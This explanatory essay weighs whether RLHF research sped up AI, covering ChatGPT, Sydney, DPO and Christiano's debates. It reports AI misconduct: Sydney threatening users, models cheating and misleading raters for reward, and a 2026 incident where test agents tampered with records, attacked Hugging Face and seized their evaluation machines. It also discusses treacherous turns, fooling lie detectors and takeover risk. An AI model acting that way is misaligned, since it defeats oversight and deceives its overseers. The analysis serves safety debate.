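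Standard tests show almost no benefit from RLHF. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. It found text-davinci-003 about level with text-davinci-002 on most of them and worse at judging whether a review is positive or negative. It also lists text-davinci-003 as worse at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, but elsewhere ranks it best of the six on that task when the prompt contains no examples. Small differences in these results are not very reliable, because the researchers tested text-davinci-003 on whole datasets but text-davinci-002 on samples of 1,000 items, and every model's score changed with the wording of the prompt.

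The two sets of results are consistent if RLHF mainly taught the model to use abilities it already had in ways that people like. RLHF would then have sped up AI mainly by making it easier to sell. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant warned against relying on average scores, because scores on ordinary test questions are a poor guide to how a product behaves when many people try to make it misbehave.

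The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, so it had already learned from human judgements. The gap between it and text-davinci-003 measures the extra value of a reward model and reinforcement learning, and leaves out much of what human feedback had already contributed. Some people count imitation of top-rated outputs as a simple form of RLHF, and by that definition both models were trained with it. OpenAI also warned in its documentation that it used the best data available at the time for each model, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different training method. That would exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning.

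### The chat window and the free website

ChatGPT was not central to OpenAI's plans in 2022. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led its creation, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the company's reinforcement learning work focused mainly on instruction-following models because those were the models it sold. Friends and family already had access to a chat model when GPT-4 finished training in August, but colleagues were so excited by the first instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4 that they forgot about chat for a while.

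Schulman thinks the chat format made the model better as well as easier for the public to use. The older task of completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" was vague, and it confused both the model and the people writing and rating answers. Everyone had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so raters found chat easier to judge, which improved the fine-tuning data. The model developed a more consistent character and got better at recognising its own limitations. Crediting RLHF with a fixed share of ChatGPT's quality ignores the effect of the format, because the same method produced a less reliable assistant with the older one.

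Christiano thinks ChatGPT's format and free release mattered much more to its success than RLHF. In his replies to critics, he describes the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as real but modest. He believes ChatGPT took off because it talked directly with users, anyone could try it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thinks something would eventually have made the public notice, probably the release of GPT-4 if nothing did so earlier. He expects that supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

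His main opponent in the discussion wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This can't be right as a description of the models, because ChatGPT also had a new base model and was trained on conversations. A user made a better argument for the same side. They had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and been unimpressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it appeared. Another user thought ChatGPT was roughly equal to text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

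Sales of earlier models can't settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, because text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, came out only a few days before ChatGPT. Its predecessors, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had supervised training only, according to Ye and colleagues, who relied on OpenAI's documentation. If text-davinci-003 had been on sale for a year without much notice, that would be strong evidence that RLHF alone was not enough, but a few days without much notice is very weak evidence.

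### Whether simpler training could have produced it

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. Schulman answered that they could have made something "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been available there. He thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to imitate text that it would not have produced itself. But repeatedly correcting the model's own answers and training it on the corrections would have come "pretty close", though it would not have been easy. Schulman had built ChatGPT and had spent his career on reinforcement learning, so he had little reason to understate its role. However, the repeated corrections he describes are also a form of human feedback.

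Later experiments mostly support him. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases, but only 43 percent against GPT-4. The experiment shows that a small set of excellent examples could greatly improve a strong base model's answers. It doesn't show that RLHF was useless, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models and "at least as good" includes ties. Many of the examples also came from online forums, where readers' votes had already helped separate good answers from bad.

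Supervised training also had a large effect on standard test scores. In figures compiled by *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023), the base model of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, scored 22.7 on SQuAD with no worked examples in the prompt. FLAN, which Google made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning on public tasks, scored 80.0, compared with 78.2 for text-davinci-003. But on the later version of SQuAD, which includes questions that have no answer in the passage, FLAN scored only 44.2, compared with 76.5 for text-davinci-003.

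Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, removed the reinforcement learning but kept the human comparisons. It relies on a mathematical property of the training objective that OpenAI had used since 2019, the reward model's score minus the drift penalty. If a model maximizes that objective perfectly, one can work backwards from its probabilities to the score that each answer must have had:

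Score of an answer = β × ln(p_new / p_original) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and fine-tuning has made the preferred answer 100 times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. The scores are then 0.46 and −0.23, each plus the constant. The gap is 0.69, and the formula for comparisons gives a probability of about 67 percent that a person prefers the first answer. Training directly raises this probability across all the comparisons, much like ordinary supervised training.

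In a test on Reddit posts judged by GPT-4, this method's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for standard RLHF. The models had at most 6 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about systems the size of ChatGPT. The method was also published half a year after ChatGPT launched. Still, the result suggests that the computationally demanding reinforcement learning stage was easier to replace than the human comparisons.

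Comparisons might teach a model things that examples cannot. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that people differ less when they choose between answers than when they write them, and that a model learns from the contrast between its own good and bad attempts. The survey recommends supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, which works well only from a good starting point. RLHF also needs good data. *FLASK* (2023) compared Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion weights, with a version that had gone through RLHF. Logical thinking improved but most other skills got worse, perhaps because the RLHF data was poorer than the conversations Vicuna had learned from.

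Some more recent evidence favours reinforcement learning. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) compared training methods for very long pieces of writing, using two base models, one of which had extra pre-training. With supervised fine-tuning, starting from the better base model raised the score on a writing benchmark only from 964 to 971. With reinforcement learning, it raised the score from 1,221 to 1,447. The quality of the examples limited the supervised models, while the models trained with reinforcement learning could keep improving on their own attempts. If the same holds more widely, the value of RLHF grows with the strength of the base model, and an experiment on a small or weak model will underestimate it. However, the comparison concerns reinforcement learning in general, not RLHF specifically, and better supervised examples could have been bought.

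By 2024, fine-tuning of all kinds had become a large source of improvement in OpenAI's models. Schulman said that most of the gain from the original GPT-4 to the 2024 version came from training done after pre-training. The gain was about 100 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means that people prefer the newer version about 64 percent of the time. He credited more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of release and data collection, and did not single out reinforcement learning.

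Overall, the evidence suggests that OpenAI could have built a supervised chatbot in late 2022 that gave good answers most of the time, though building it would have been more trouble and the answers would have been somewhat worse. There is weaker evidence about how often such a chatbot would have embarrassed the company. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay guessed that RLHF makes a modest difference to good answers and a larger one to bad answers, and that companies decide whether to release a product based largely on the bad ones.

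### Sydney and the other chatbots

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, insulted and threatened some users and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

To critics of RLHF research, this looked like a natural experiment. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had guessed from Sydney's behaviour that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Christiano's opponent concluded that supervised training was the next best method, that Microsoft had worked on it for months, and that the result was "economically unviable". If so, even a large company needed RLHF to make a product it could sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

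Another participant instead accepted Branwen's view that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and thought supervised fine-tuning on highly rated data could have done much better. For instance, Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, although both lacked RLHF. Christiano's opponent thought this plausible but doubted it enough to offer a bet that more supervised training would still leave failures far worse than ChatGPT's. Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. Users planted pages about Sydney for it to find, which let them provoke it in a way unrelated to its fine-tuning.

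Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. This did not establish how Microsoft had fine-tuned the model, so the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF is still an inference by outsiders. Schulman's account to Patel weakens that inference. He said OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the same reinforcement learning methods as its instruction-following models and also gave some "pretty unhinged outputs", though he did not mention Bing. If an early GPT-4 could behave erratically even after RLHF, then erratic behaviour is poor evidence that a chatbot never had it. The Bing episode does show that a strong model in a chat window was not enough for a trouble-free launch, but it can't show which missing ingredient caused the trouble.

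LaMDA could hold a conversation without RLHF, but Google gave the public very little access to it. Christiano's critic argued that the biggest obstacle for earlier chatbots had been keeping them from saying controversial things, and Google's caution fits that view. Christiano replied that the main problem was that their underlying models were much weaker. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, impressed many people with what looked like prompting and fine-tuning on role-play dialogue. It may therefore have been a popular chatbot without RLHF, but outsiders did not know whether the company used RLHF.

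Anthropic is the clearest contrasting case. According to Christiano, it had trained an assistant extremely similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT's launch, but used it for research and deliberately passed up the publicity, even though a demonstration would have helped it raise money. Without a public release, RLHF therefore attracted almost no attention. Christiano concludes that people who want to slow the race should object to laboratories generating hype, not to safety research that makes products work better.

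The critic used these comparisons differently. He noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no laboratory apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and that Anthropic hardly counted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He was not quite right about the laboratories, since DeepMind published Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But one of Sparrow's authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had led the first language work at OpenAI, so all three groups with the method had close ties to the same small circle of safety researchers. This is good evidence that others were slow to adopt RLHF, but it can't show how long they would have waited once chatbots had become obviously profitable.

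### What the launch set off

By the estimates of the time, ChatGPT grew faster than any consumer service before it. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic data that it had 13 million visitors a day that month, more than twice as many as in December. Microsoft made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building the technology into Bing and its Office programs.

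In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how Google and Meta reacted to ChatGPT. Leaders at Google declared a "code red". After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but executives adopted the plan only after ChatGPT frightened them. Google later merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to build the Gemini models. At Meta, researchers had asked for resources to build large language models after GPT-3 and had been scraping together their own. After ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg regretted having stayed out and gave the technology the company's full support.

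Hao reports the same change among investors. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, companies and investors other than OpenAI and its backers did not commit unlimited sums to larger models until ChatGPT appeared. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however talented, could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without clearly explaining its use. Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models once ChatGPT showed that they could hope to earn the money back.

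Her account is strong evidence that a popular product prompted these companies to act when research results had not, but it is much weaker evidence about RLHF. Executives were reacting to the number of users and the threat to their business, and would presumably have reacted the same way to a supervised chatbot with as many users. How much blame or credit RLHF deserves therefore depends on whether such a chatbot would have been good enough to release and keep online, which is the question with the least evidence.

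## The case that RLHF research did more good than harm, and the replies

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends his work on human feedback against the charge that it brought dangerous AI closer. He is not a neutral source, since the work was his own and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. But he set out the case against his work in some detail, and several of the best replies are in the comments under the essay. He later added a footnote because readers, including the scientist Michael Nielsen, had interpreted the essay in very different ways.

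The defence rests on a view of alignment that Christiano has held since 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible strategy is to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model to take highly rated actions. RLHF is the most basic version of this strategy. He expected it to run into trouble, partly because consequences are hard to judge and partly because a model might behave well throughout training and then turn on its overseers too fast for anyone to respond, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He did not know whether such problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. If they become fatal only afterwards, an imperfect method could work long enough for AI to help find a better one.

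Some of Christiano's critics think the whole approach is unworkable. He accepts that if they are right, this is a powerful argument against RLHF research, since most of the benefits he claims would not exist.

### What the early work was meant to make possible

Christiano thinks it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before someone has solved the basic ones. A researcher who warned in 2017 that a model trained on human ratings would learn to mislead its raters would have had no such model to study, and her colleagues could see plenty of ordinary failures that didn't involve deception. Once RLHF exists, she can test her prediction. Building the basic method also shows which other projects are unnecessary. Christiano argues that much earlier alignment research was needed only if learning from human judgement took impossibly many judgements, and the 2017 experiments suggested that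 it didn't.

Christiano wrote in the comments that the objection to this argument he found most compelling was that most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to give interesting results on Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on ideas better suited to small models. This means the early work gave them much less of a head start than the argument claims. It still gave them some, because the 2020 summarisation project had already shown, with models of only a few billion weights, how a reward model fails when a system optimizes too hard against it.

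Christiano also argues that more ambitious proposals use the same components as RLHF. Debate and recursive reward modelling both need a model that has learned to predict an expensive judge's verdict. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants they have already trained to help them evaluate the next system. He considers both proposals plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people. But the shared components help safety only as much as the proposals that use them, and debate is still at the research stage.

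Christiano also values the practical skill that researchers gain by turning theory into working systems. He cites his long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that people can build complicated things in small steps, fixing problems as they arise. He thinks the critics' implicit alternative is a safety community that avoids every problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps engineering altogether, which would leave it badly prepared when it finally had a method worth implementing.

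This is a good argument for doing engineering but a weaker one for this particular project, which produced skills that are useful for more than safety. Christiano wrote in the comments that the big argument for a negative impact is about safety-minded people being involved in training language models at all, rather than about RLHF. He didn't accept that argument but found it a more interesting disagreement. It is broader because a safety team that trains language models also builds infrastructure and expertise that its laboratory can use for other purposes, and avoiding RLHF would not have prevented that.

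Critics can also overstate the charge. One commenter believed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy. Christiano replied that Google researchers with no special interest in safety had introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT uses, and that Alec Radford had developed GPT's pre-training at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The commenter checked this and agreed.

### Would others have done it anyway?

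Christiano first responds to the charge of harm by arguing that RLHF had little effect on what AI companies earned, because imitation works nearly as well. The comparisons between OpenAI's models partly support him. Admirers of his work often describe it differently. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced him to journalists by crediting RLHF with making public chatbots possible and giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, 2026). Hinton meant this as praise, but critics of RLHF research base their argument on the same claim. His remark is little evidence either way, because he was not comparing RLHF with the best supervised chatbot that OpenAI could have built.

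Christiano also argues that RLHF will matter more over time, but that it also becomes more certain that someone else would have developed it. He expects that John Schulman, ChatGPT's lead developer, who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have made something equally good without the earlier safety work. Christiano's main critic in the comments replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The critic said he would be more convinced by RLHF teams at organisations unconnected with Christiano's circle, and at the time there were few or none.

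The critic also complained that defenders of RLHF had changed their argument. He recalled people telling him, in the two years before ChatGPT, that a lack of RLHF was unlikely to be holding back sales, because otherwise capabilities researchers would already be working on it. They also said that their own work on RLHF was valuable because it might not otherwise happen. He remembered Christiano making the first argument, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that he had aimed to do it before it mattered commercially. Whoever made the argument about sales, it was a poor forecast, because low commercial interest in RLHF in 2020 did not mean that the method had no commercial value.

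A commenter also challenged Christiano's claim that safety researchers account for only a small share of progress, arguing that advancing capabilities is much easier than advancing alignment. Christiano replied that capabilities are easier for everyone to advance, which raises the contributions of safety researchers and the rest of the field together and leaves their ratio unchanged. He is right about the ratio, but as he acknowledges, an average doesn't establish what happened in a particular case, and critics chose RLHF because it looked like an exception.

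The same commenter argued to him that the early work on RLHF did no good, whether or not other people would have developed it anyway. If they would have, the work changed nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it was harmful because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano answered both parts of the commenter's argument. On the first, he wrote that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also be neutral, since someone else would have done it. On the second, he replied that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the beneficial ones.

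He is right that the dilemma fails, but the same reasoning about timing applies to the harm, since better AI products also came sooner. He therefore needs a reason to think the early years helped safety more than they helped sales, and the comments contain three possible reasons.

One argument is that follow-up research could begin sooner, but his own concession about model size greatly weakens it. Another is that the early research took place before there was much of a market for it. This is true of 2017 to 2020, when better summaries of Reddit posts had little commercial value, though the same research later became the starting point for InstructGPT.

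His remaining reason is about how companies would have improved their models without RLHF. Christiano wanted them to adopt something clean and flexible rather than a hackier method "with no knob to change the reward function". If raters turn out to favour copied sentences, a developer using RLHF can rewrite the raters' instructions, retrain the reward model and try again. A developer who blocks bad answers with a list of hand-written rules has no obvious way to add a better measure of what people want. The concession doesn't weaken this benefit, which doesn't depend on how soon debate started to work. Its size does depend on how long companies would have relied on the cruder methods, which would have been a short time if RLHF was certain to arrive soon.

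### When early progress buys safety later

Christiano also argues that avoiding RLHF would have been a poor way to slow AI down even if it had worked. He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. Such a tactic harms everyone who uses the system, and its hoped-for benefit is indirect.

Christiano's more important argument is that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have realised later how capable language models were, and money and talent would then have arrived all at once. For a similar reason, he would prefer the first AI able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A few large companies can quickly raise their spending from $1 billion to $10 billion, but the next tenfold increase is much harder to pay for, so a field that has already grown has less room for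 a sudden jump. Because he also expects most useful safety work to come late, he concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

Christiano put rough numbers on this in October 2023. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, he would expect to lose half, or perhaps two-thirds, of the year gained, because researchers would later make the easy discoveries faster. A 12-month slowdown would then delay dangerous AI by only four to six months.

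The same numbers show what has to be true for early progress to help. Suppose a product like ChatGPT makes the world take AI seriously 12 months sooner, and dangerous AI then arrives four to six months sooner. The period before the awakening is 12 months shorter. The period between the awakening and the danger is six to eight months longer. If c is the share of a slowdown that faster progress later takes back, early progress improves safety when

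Value of a month after the awakening ÷ value of a month before it > 1 / c

If c is two-thirds, early progress helps only if a month after the awakening is worth more than one and a half months before it. If c is one-half, a month after must be worth more than two months before. If nothing is taken back, c is zero and early progress never helps.

Christiano has a strong case that an extra month in the years when he worked on RLHF would have done little to reduce the risk, since few people in 2018 were working on it. He told Patel that the world was preparing much faster after ChatGPT than before it, and that each delay in public alarm would leave less time between that alarm and real danger. But GPT-4, which he thought might otherwise have caused the alarm, came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT added little warning time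 and caused only a small speed-up.

The value of c is much less certain, and it need not be the same for every kind of speed-up. The overhang argument works best when early progress uses up something already available, such as an easy discovery or a rich company's unspent money. But a popular product can also create new resources. In the same interview, Christiano said that a pause would do more harm than good if chip makers kept expanding production during it, but that in practice they couldn't, because production depends on demand. By the same reasoning, a product that raises demand for AI leads companies to build chips sooner than they otherwise would have. That part of the speed-up isn't offset by slower progress later, which lowers c.

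Christiano did not think the overhang was large enough to make acceleration beneficial in 2023. He said slower AI development would be good on balance. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful, judged only by its effect on speed, but he was unsure and thought the harm was much smaller than that of speeding up AI generally. He still considered alignment research worthwhile overall, because he expected it to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

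He also defended that verdict by arguing that if the only reason to slow AI down were to leave time for alignment research, alignment research could not do more harm than good by speeding AI up. This holds for alignment research as a whole, since extra time doesn't help alignment if nobody works on it, but it doesn't hold for every project. A project that achieves as much for safety as the whole field does in a week, but brings dangerous AI two weeks closer, leaves less safety work done by the time it arrives. Christiano noted that the time could also be used to pass new laws, build institutions for measuring what AI can do, and prepare for its abuse by authoritarian governments. A delay helps with all of these, while RLHF contributes little to them.

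Christiano conceded more to his critics about authoritarian abuse when he spoke to Patel than he had in the essay. He said that making AI do what its owner wants is part of making the technology work, so it adds to every harm that working AI can cause. A ruler with obedient AI systems no longer needs the cooperation of large numbers of people. Someone who fears this more than a takeover by AI could reasonably conclude that alignment research is harmful. Christiano answered that leaving AI unreliable has greater downsides than most other ways of holding it back, and that a society worried about AI should first restrict computing power or the development of powerful models. That is sensible advice for a government, but an individual researcher in 2018 could not restrict anybody's computing power. The researcher could, however, choose which methods to develop and publish.

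According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano now says that AI has advanced far faster than he anticipated, and that data from late 2026 are consistent with the pace having roughly doubled within six to 12 months. So the early growth was not followed by a slowdown. But the overhang argument predicts only that later progress will be less abrupt than it would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe what 2026 would have looked like without ChatGPT. The past three years therefore neither refute the argument nor support it.

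### Does RLHF hide problems?

Another objection is that RLHF trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad rather than behavior that is bad. Once the visible symptoms are gone, researchers lose both the chance to study the underlying problem and the pressure to fix it.

Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check its decisions, much as human raters checked the reward model in the 2020 summarisation project. He argues that human feedback therefore makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its judge. He also doubts that leaving superficial problems unfixed would force anyone to find a deep solution. A company whose chatbot insults people will use whatever quick fix it can find, and will eventually use RLHF if that would solve the problem.

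The second reply is more persuasive about companies than about researchers' own beliefs. A well-behaved chatbot can make everyone overconfident, including people who know in principle that its good behaviour might be shallow. Christiano calls the idea that surface problems drive people to deep fixes "unreasonably optimistic". He may be right, but this is a judgement about how organisations behave, and he gives no specific examples.

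One commenter thought that deliberately producing failures was itself dangerous. Christiano's essay encourages researchers to create small laboratory versions of problems that could eventually be catastrophic, such as a model that behaves well in training and then turns on a weak overseer. The commenter compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. He also doubted that such demonstrations would persuade anyone of the right thing, because he thought people would have time to fix a failure that appears in weak systems.

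Christiano replied that the comparison with viruses fails for the typical experiment, because a weak model that overpowers a weak overseer can't escape and harm the world. He thought an experiment showing a model overpower its overseer would be very convincing to most machine learning researchers, and useful to anyone trying to detect the behaviour. He accepted the comparison for riskier work, such as training a model towards a dangerous ability to see how close the model is to having it. He wanted outside oversight of that work, because researchers attached to a project tend to underestimate its dangers.

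### Is it less safe than imitation?

Some critics would prefer to get useful work from a model that only predicts text. One option is supervised fine-tuning on human answers. Another, called conditioning, uses the base model without further training and gives it a prompt, such as the opening of a careful research paper, that makes the desired text a likely continuation.

A commenter who favoured conditioning argued that a base model is safer because its outputs follow what people really write. He said that training it to be polite teaches it about a world like ours except that everyone is polite. Politeness is connected to many other things, so the change may spread through the model unpredictably. He also suspected that RLHF makes models better at acting as agents with goals, which might partly explain Anthropic's results about models' apparent desire for self-preservation.

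Christiano answered that almost all the differences the commenter described also appear after supervised fine-tuning, so they give no reason to prefer imitation to RLHF. He thought some kinds of conditioning were far less safe than training a model to predict human demonstrations. For example, asking a base model what action would lead to a certain result would bring back almost all the same difficulties if it made the model more capable. He accepted one version of the worry, that a model trained on human ratings will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even by harmful means.

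Another participant gave an example of how a model's training can matter even when its outputs don't change. Suppose developers have a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of lying, and they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing. They then train a second model to copy the first one's answers exactly. The first model has also learned to satisfy the detector, so its passing is weaker evidence that it isn't lying. Training against a safety test can therefore make the test less reliable. Ordinary RLHF rewards answers that people like, not internal activity that looks honest, so it makes people's approval a less useful sign that an answer is good.

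Another commenter argued that developers know a base model optimizes for predicting the next piece of text, but don't know what a fine-tuned model optimizes for. The reply was that developers know only what each model was trained to do, which is to predict text or to earn reward, and not what either actually optimizes for. The commenter still thought fine-tuning was riskier because it uses a small number of judgements from people with biases, whereas a base model learns from an enormous body of text. A model therefore seemed more likely to learn the wrong lesson from fine-tuning.

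Christiano compared the methods at a fixed level of usefulness, which is the right comparison because a less capable model is usually safer however it was trained. On that basis, he thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than the alternatives. He described the question as complicated, suspected that the differences were small and called for experiments. He was more confident that hoping nobody would think of RLHF was not a safety plan. Based on his conversations at OpenAI before he began the work, he thought it was never remotely plausible that people would fail to try reinforcement learning on language models.

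### The benefit by late 2026

On 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, public talks on AI safety in Toronto. He and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published them in writing with a summary by Wiblin. Christiano told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he hoped they wouldn't. He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion and that his own had changed quickly. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November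 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

Much of his concern is about how training affects a model's aims. In Wiblin's summary, current training methods make models aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The lectures' main example was a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI tampered with records, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. But the agents did not come to see people as obstacles, and they did not aim to seize control of anything larger.

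This is close to the version of the objection that Christiano accepted in 2023, that a model trained for approval will seek approval by harmful means. It also supports critics who said training on scores hides problems, since a model that cheats more cleverly looks better behaved than one that cheats openly. But the lectures concern current training in general, and in much of it a program or another model does the grading, so human feedback can't be blamed for all the cheating. Training by imitation alone would have encouraged less score-chasing, but according to Christiano, companies were never going to stop at imitation.

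The evidence also supports part of his original case. He wanted researchers to be able to observe failures that they could previously only argue about, and by 2026 they could. In the Hugging Face incident, agents overpowered the system meant to judge them, which was the kind of demonstration he had described to the commenter who worried about viruses. But the incident didn't stay in the laboratory, so it was less reassuring about the other half of their argument.

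The early work has not produced a method that people can rely on for much stronger systems. Christiano told BetaKit in October that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". In the first lecture he called the available fixes "promising but partial". His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on an alternative based on theory, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

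None of this contradicts his 2023 essay, which predicted that simple versions of RLHF would run into difficulties and claimed only that they were a first step. It does reduce the benefit he can claim so far, because the value of a first step depends on the later ones. In 2023 he also replied to people who thought the approach hopeless. He argued that almost all of their arguments applied only to systems beyond human level, that nobody knew how likely deception was once developers took simple countermeasures, and that the method might improve fundamentally. Models now cheat and mislead people, even though he thinks systems that surpass humans at almost everything are still in the future. That counts against his first two points, although cheating on a test falls far short of deception that nobody can detect.

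The third point is still open. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling an AI far more capable than people. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving one another. He had a similar idea in 2015, when he thought training on human judgement might work long enough for AI to help with the rest of the problem. He now thinks this rapid improvement could begin within a year, and wants companies to slow down before it does.

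## Estimating the speed-up in days and weeks

The harm done by early RLHF work depends partly on how much sooner it made powerful AI arrive. Christiano tried to estimate this in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, while arguing with his main critic there, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Christiano at first called Habryka's figures "totally unreasonable". By the end, Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and Habryka thought eight to 16 weeks. Both were guessing, but they explained enough of their reasoning for anyone to redo the calculations.

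### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano's estimate of his own influence is the smallest. In a footnote he later added to the essay, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Over four years, or 1,461 days, a speed-up of 0.2 percent comes to about three days, 0.3 percent to 4.4 days, and 0.5 percent to about seven days.

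He also guessed that this put him among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. The two guesses are compatible. If he ranked 50th and everyone above him contributed at least 0.3 percent, then the top 50 together produced at least 15 percent of all progress, which is believable.

The percentage covers progress made while he was at OpenAI. Most of the commercial effect of RLHF came later, through ChatGPT, and he and Habryka argued about that later effect.

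### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka's starting point was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of it. When Christiano challenged the figure, Habryka worked it out from the total:

1. He guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. About $100 billion of this would go to new companies, and the rest would be spending inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft.
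2. He thought that market conditions and the success of products could change a year's total by about half.
3. He attributed half of that variation to products, which gave $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be between 8 and 20 percent of the variation due to products. He thought this was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far, and that even 40 percent would not be crazy.

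Christiano objected that if every major influence on AI investment counted for this much, together they would explain far more than all the variation, but he later corrected this argument in Habryka's favour. Independent effects partly cancel, so their typical combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squares. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion (the square root of 100 × 10²).

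Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. Their remaining disagreement was about how much time that money was worth. The simplest conversion treats progress as proportional to money:

Speed-up = 365 days × added investment ÷ total investment

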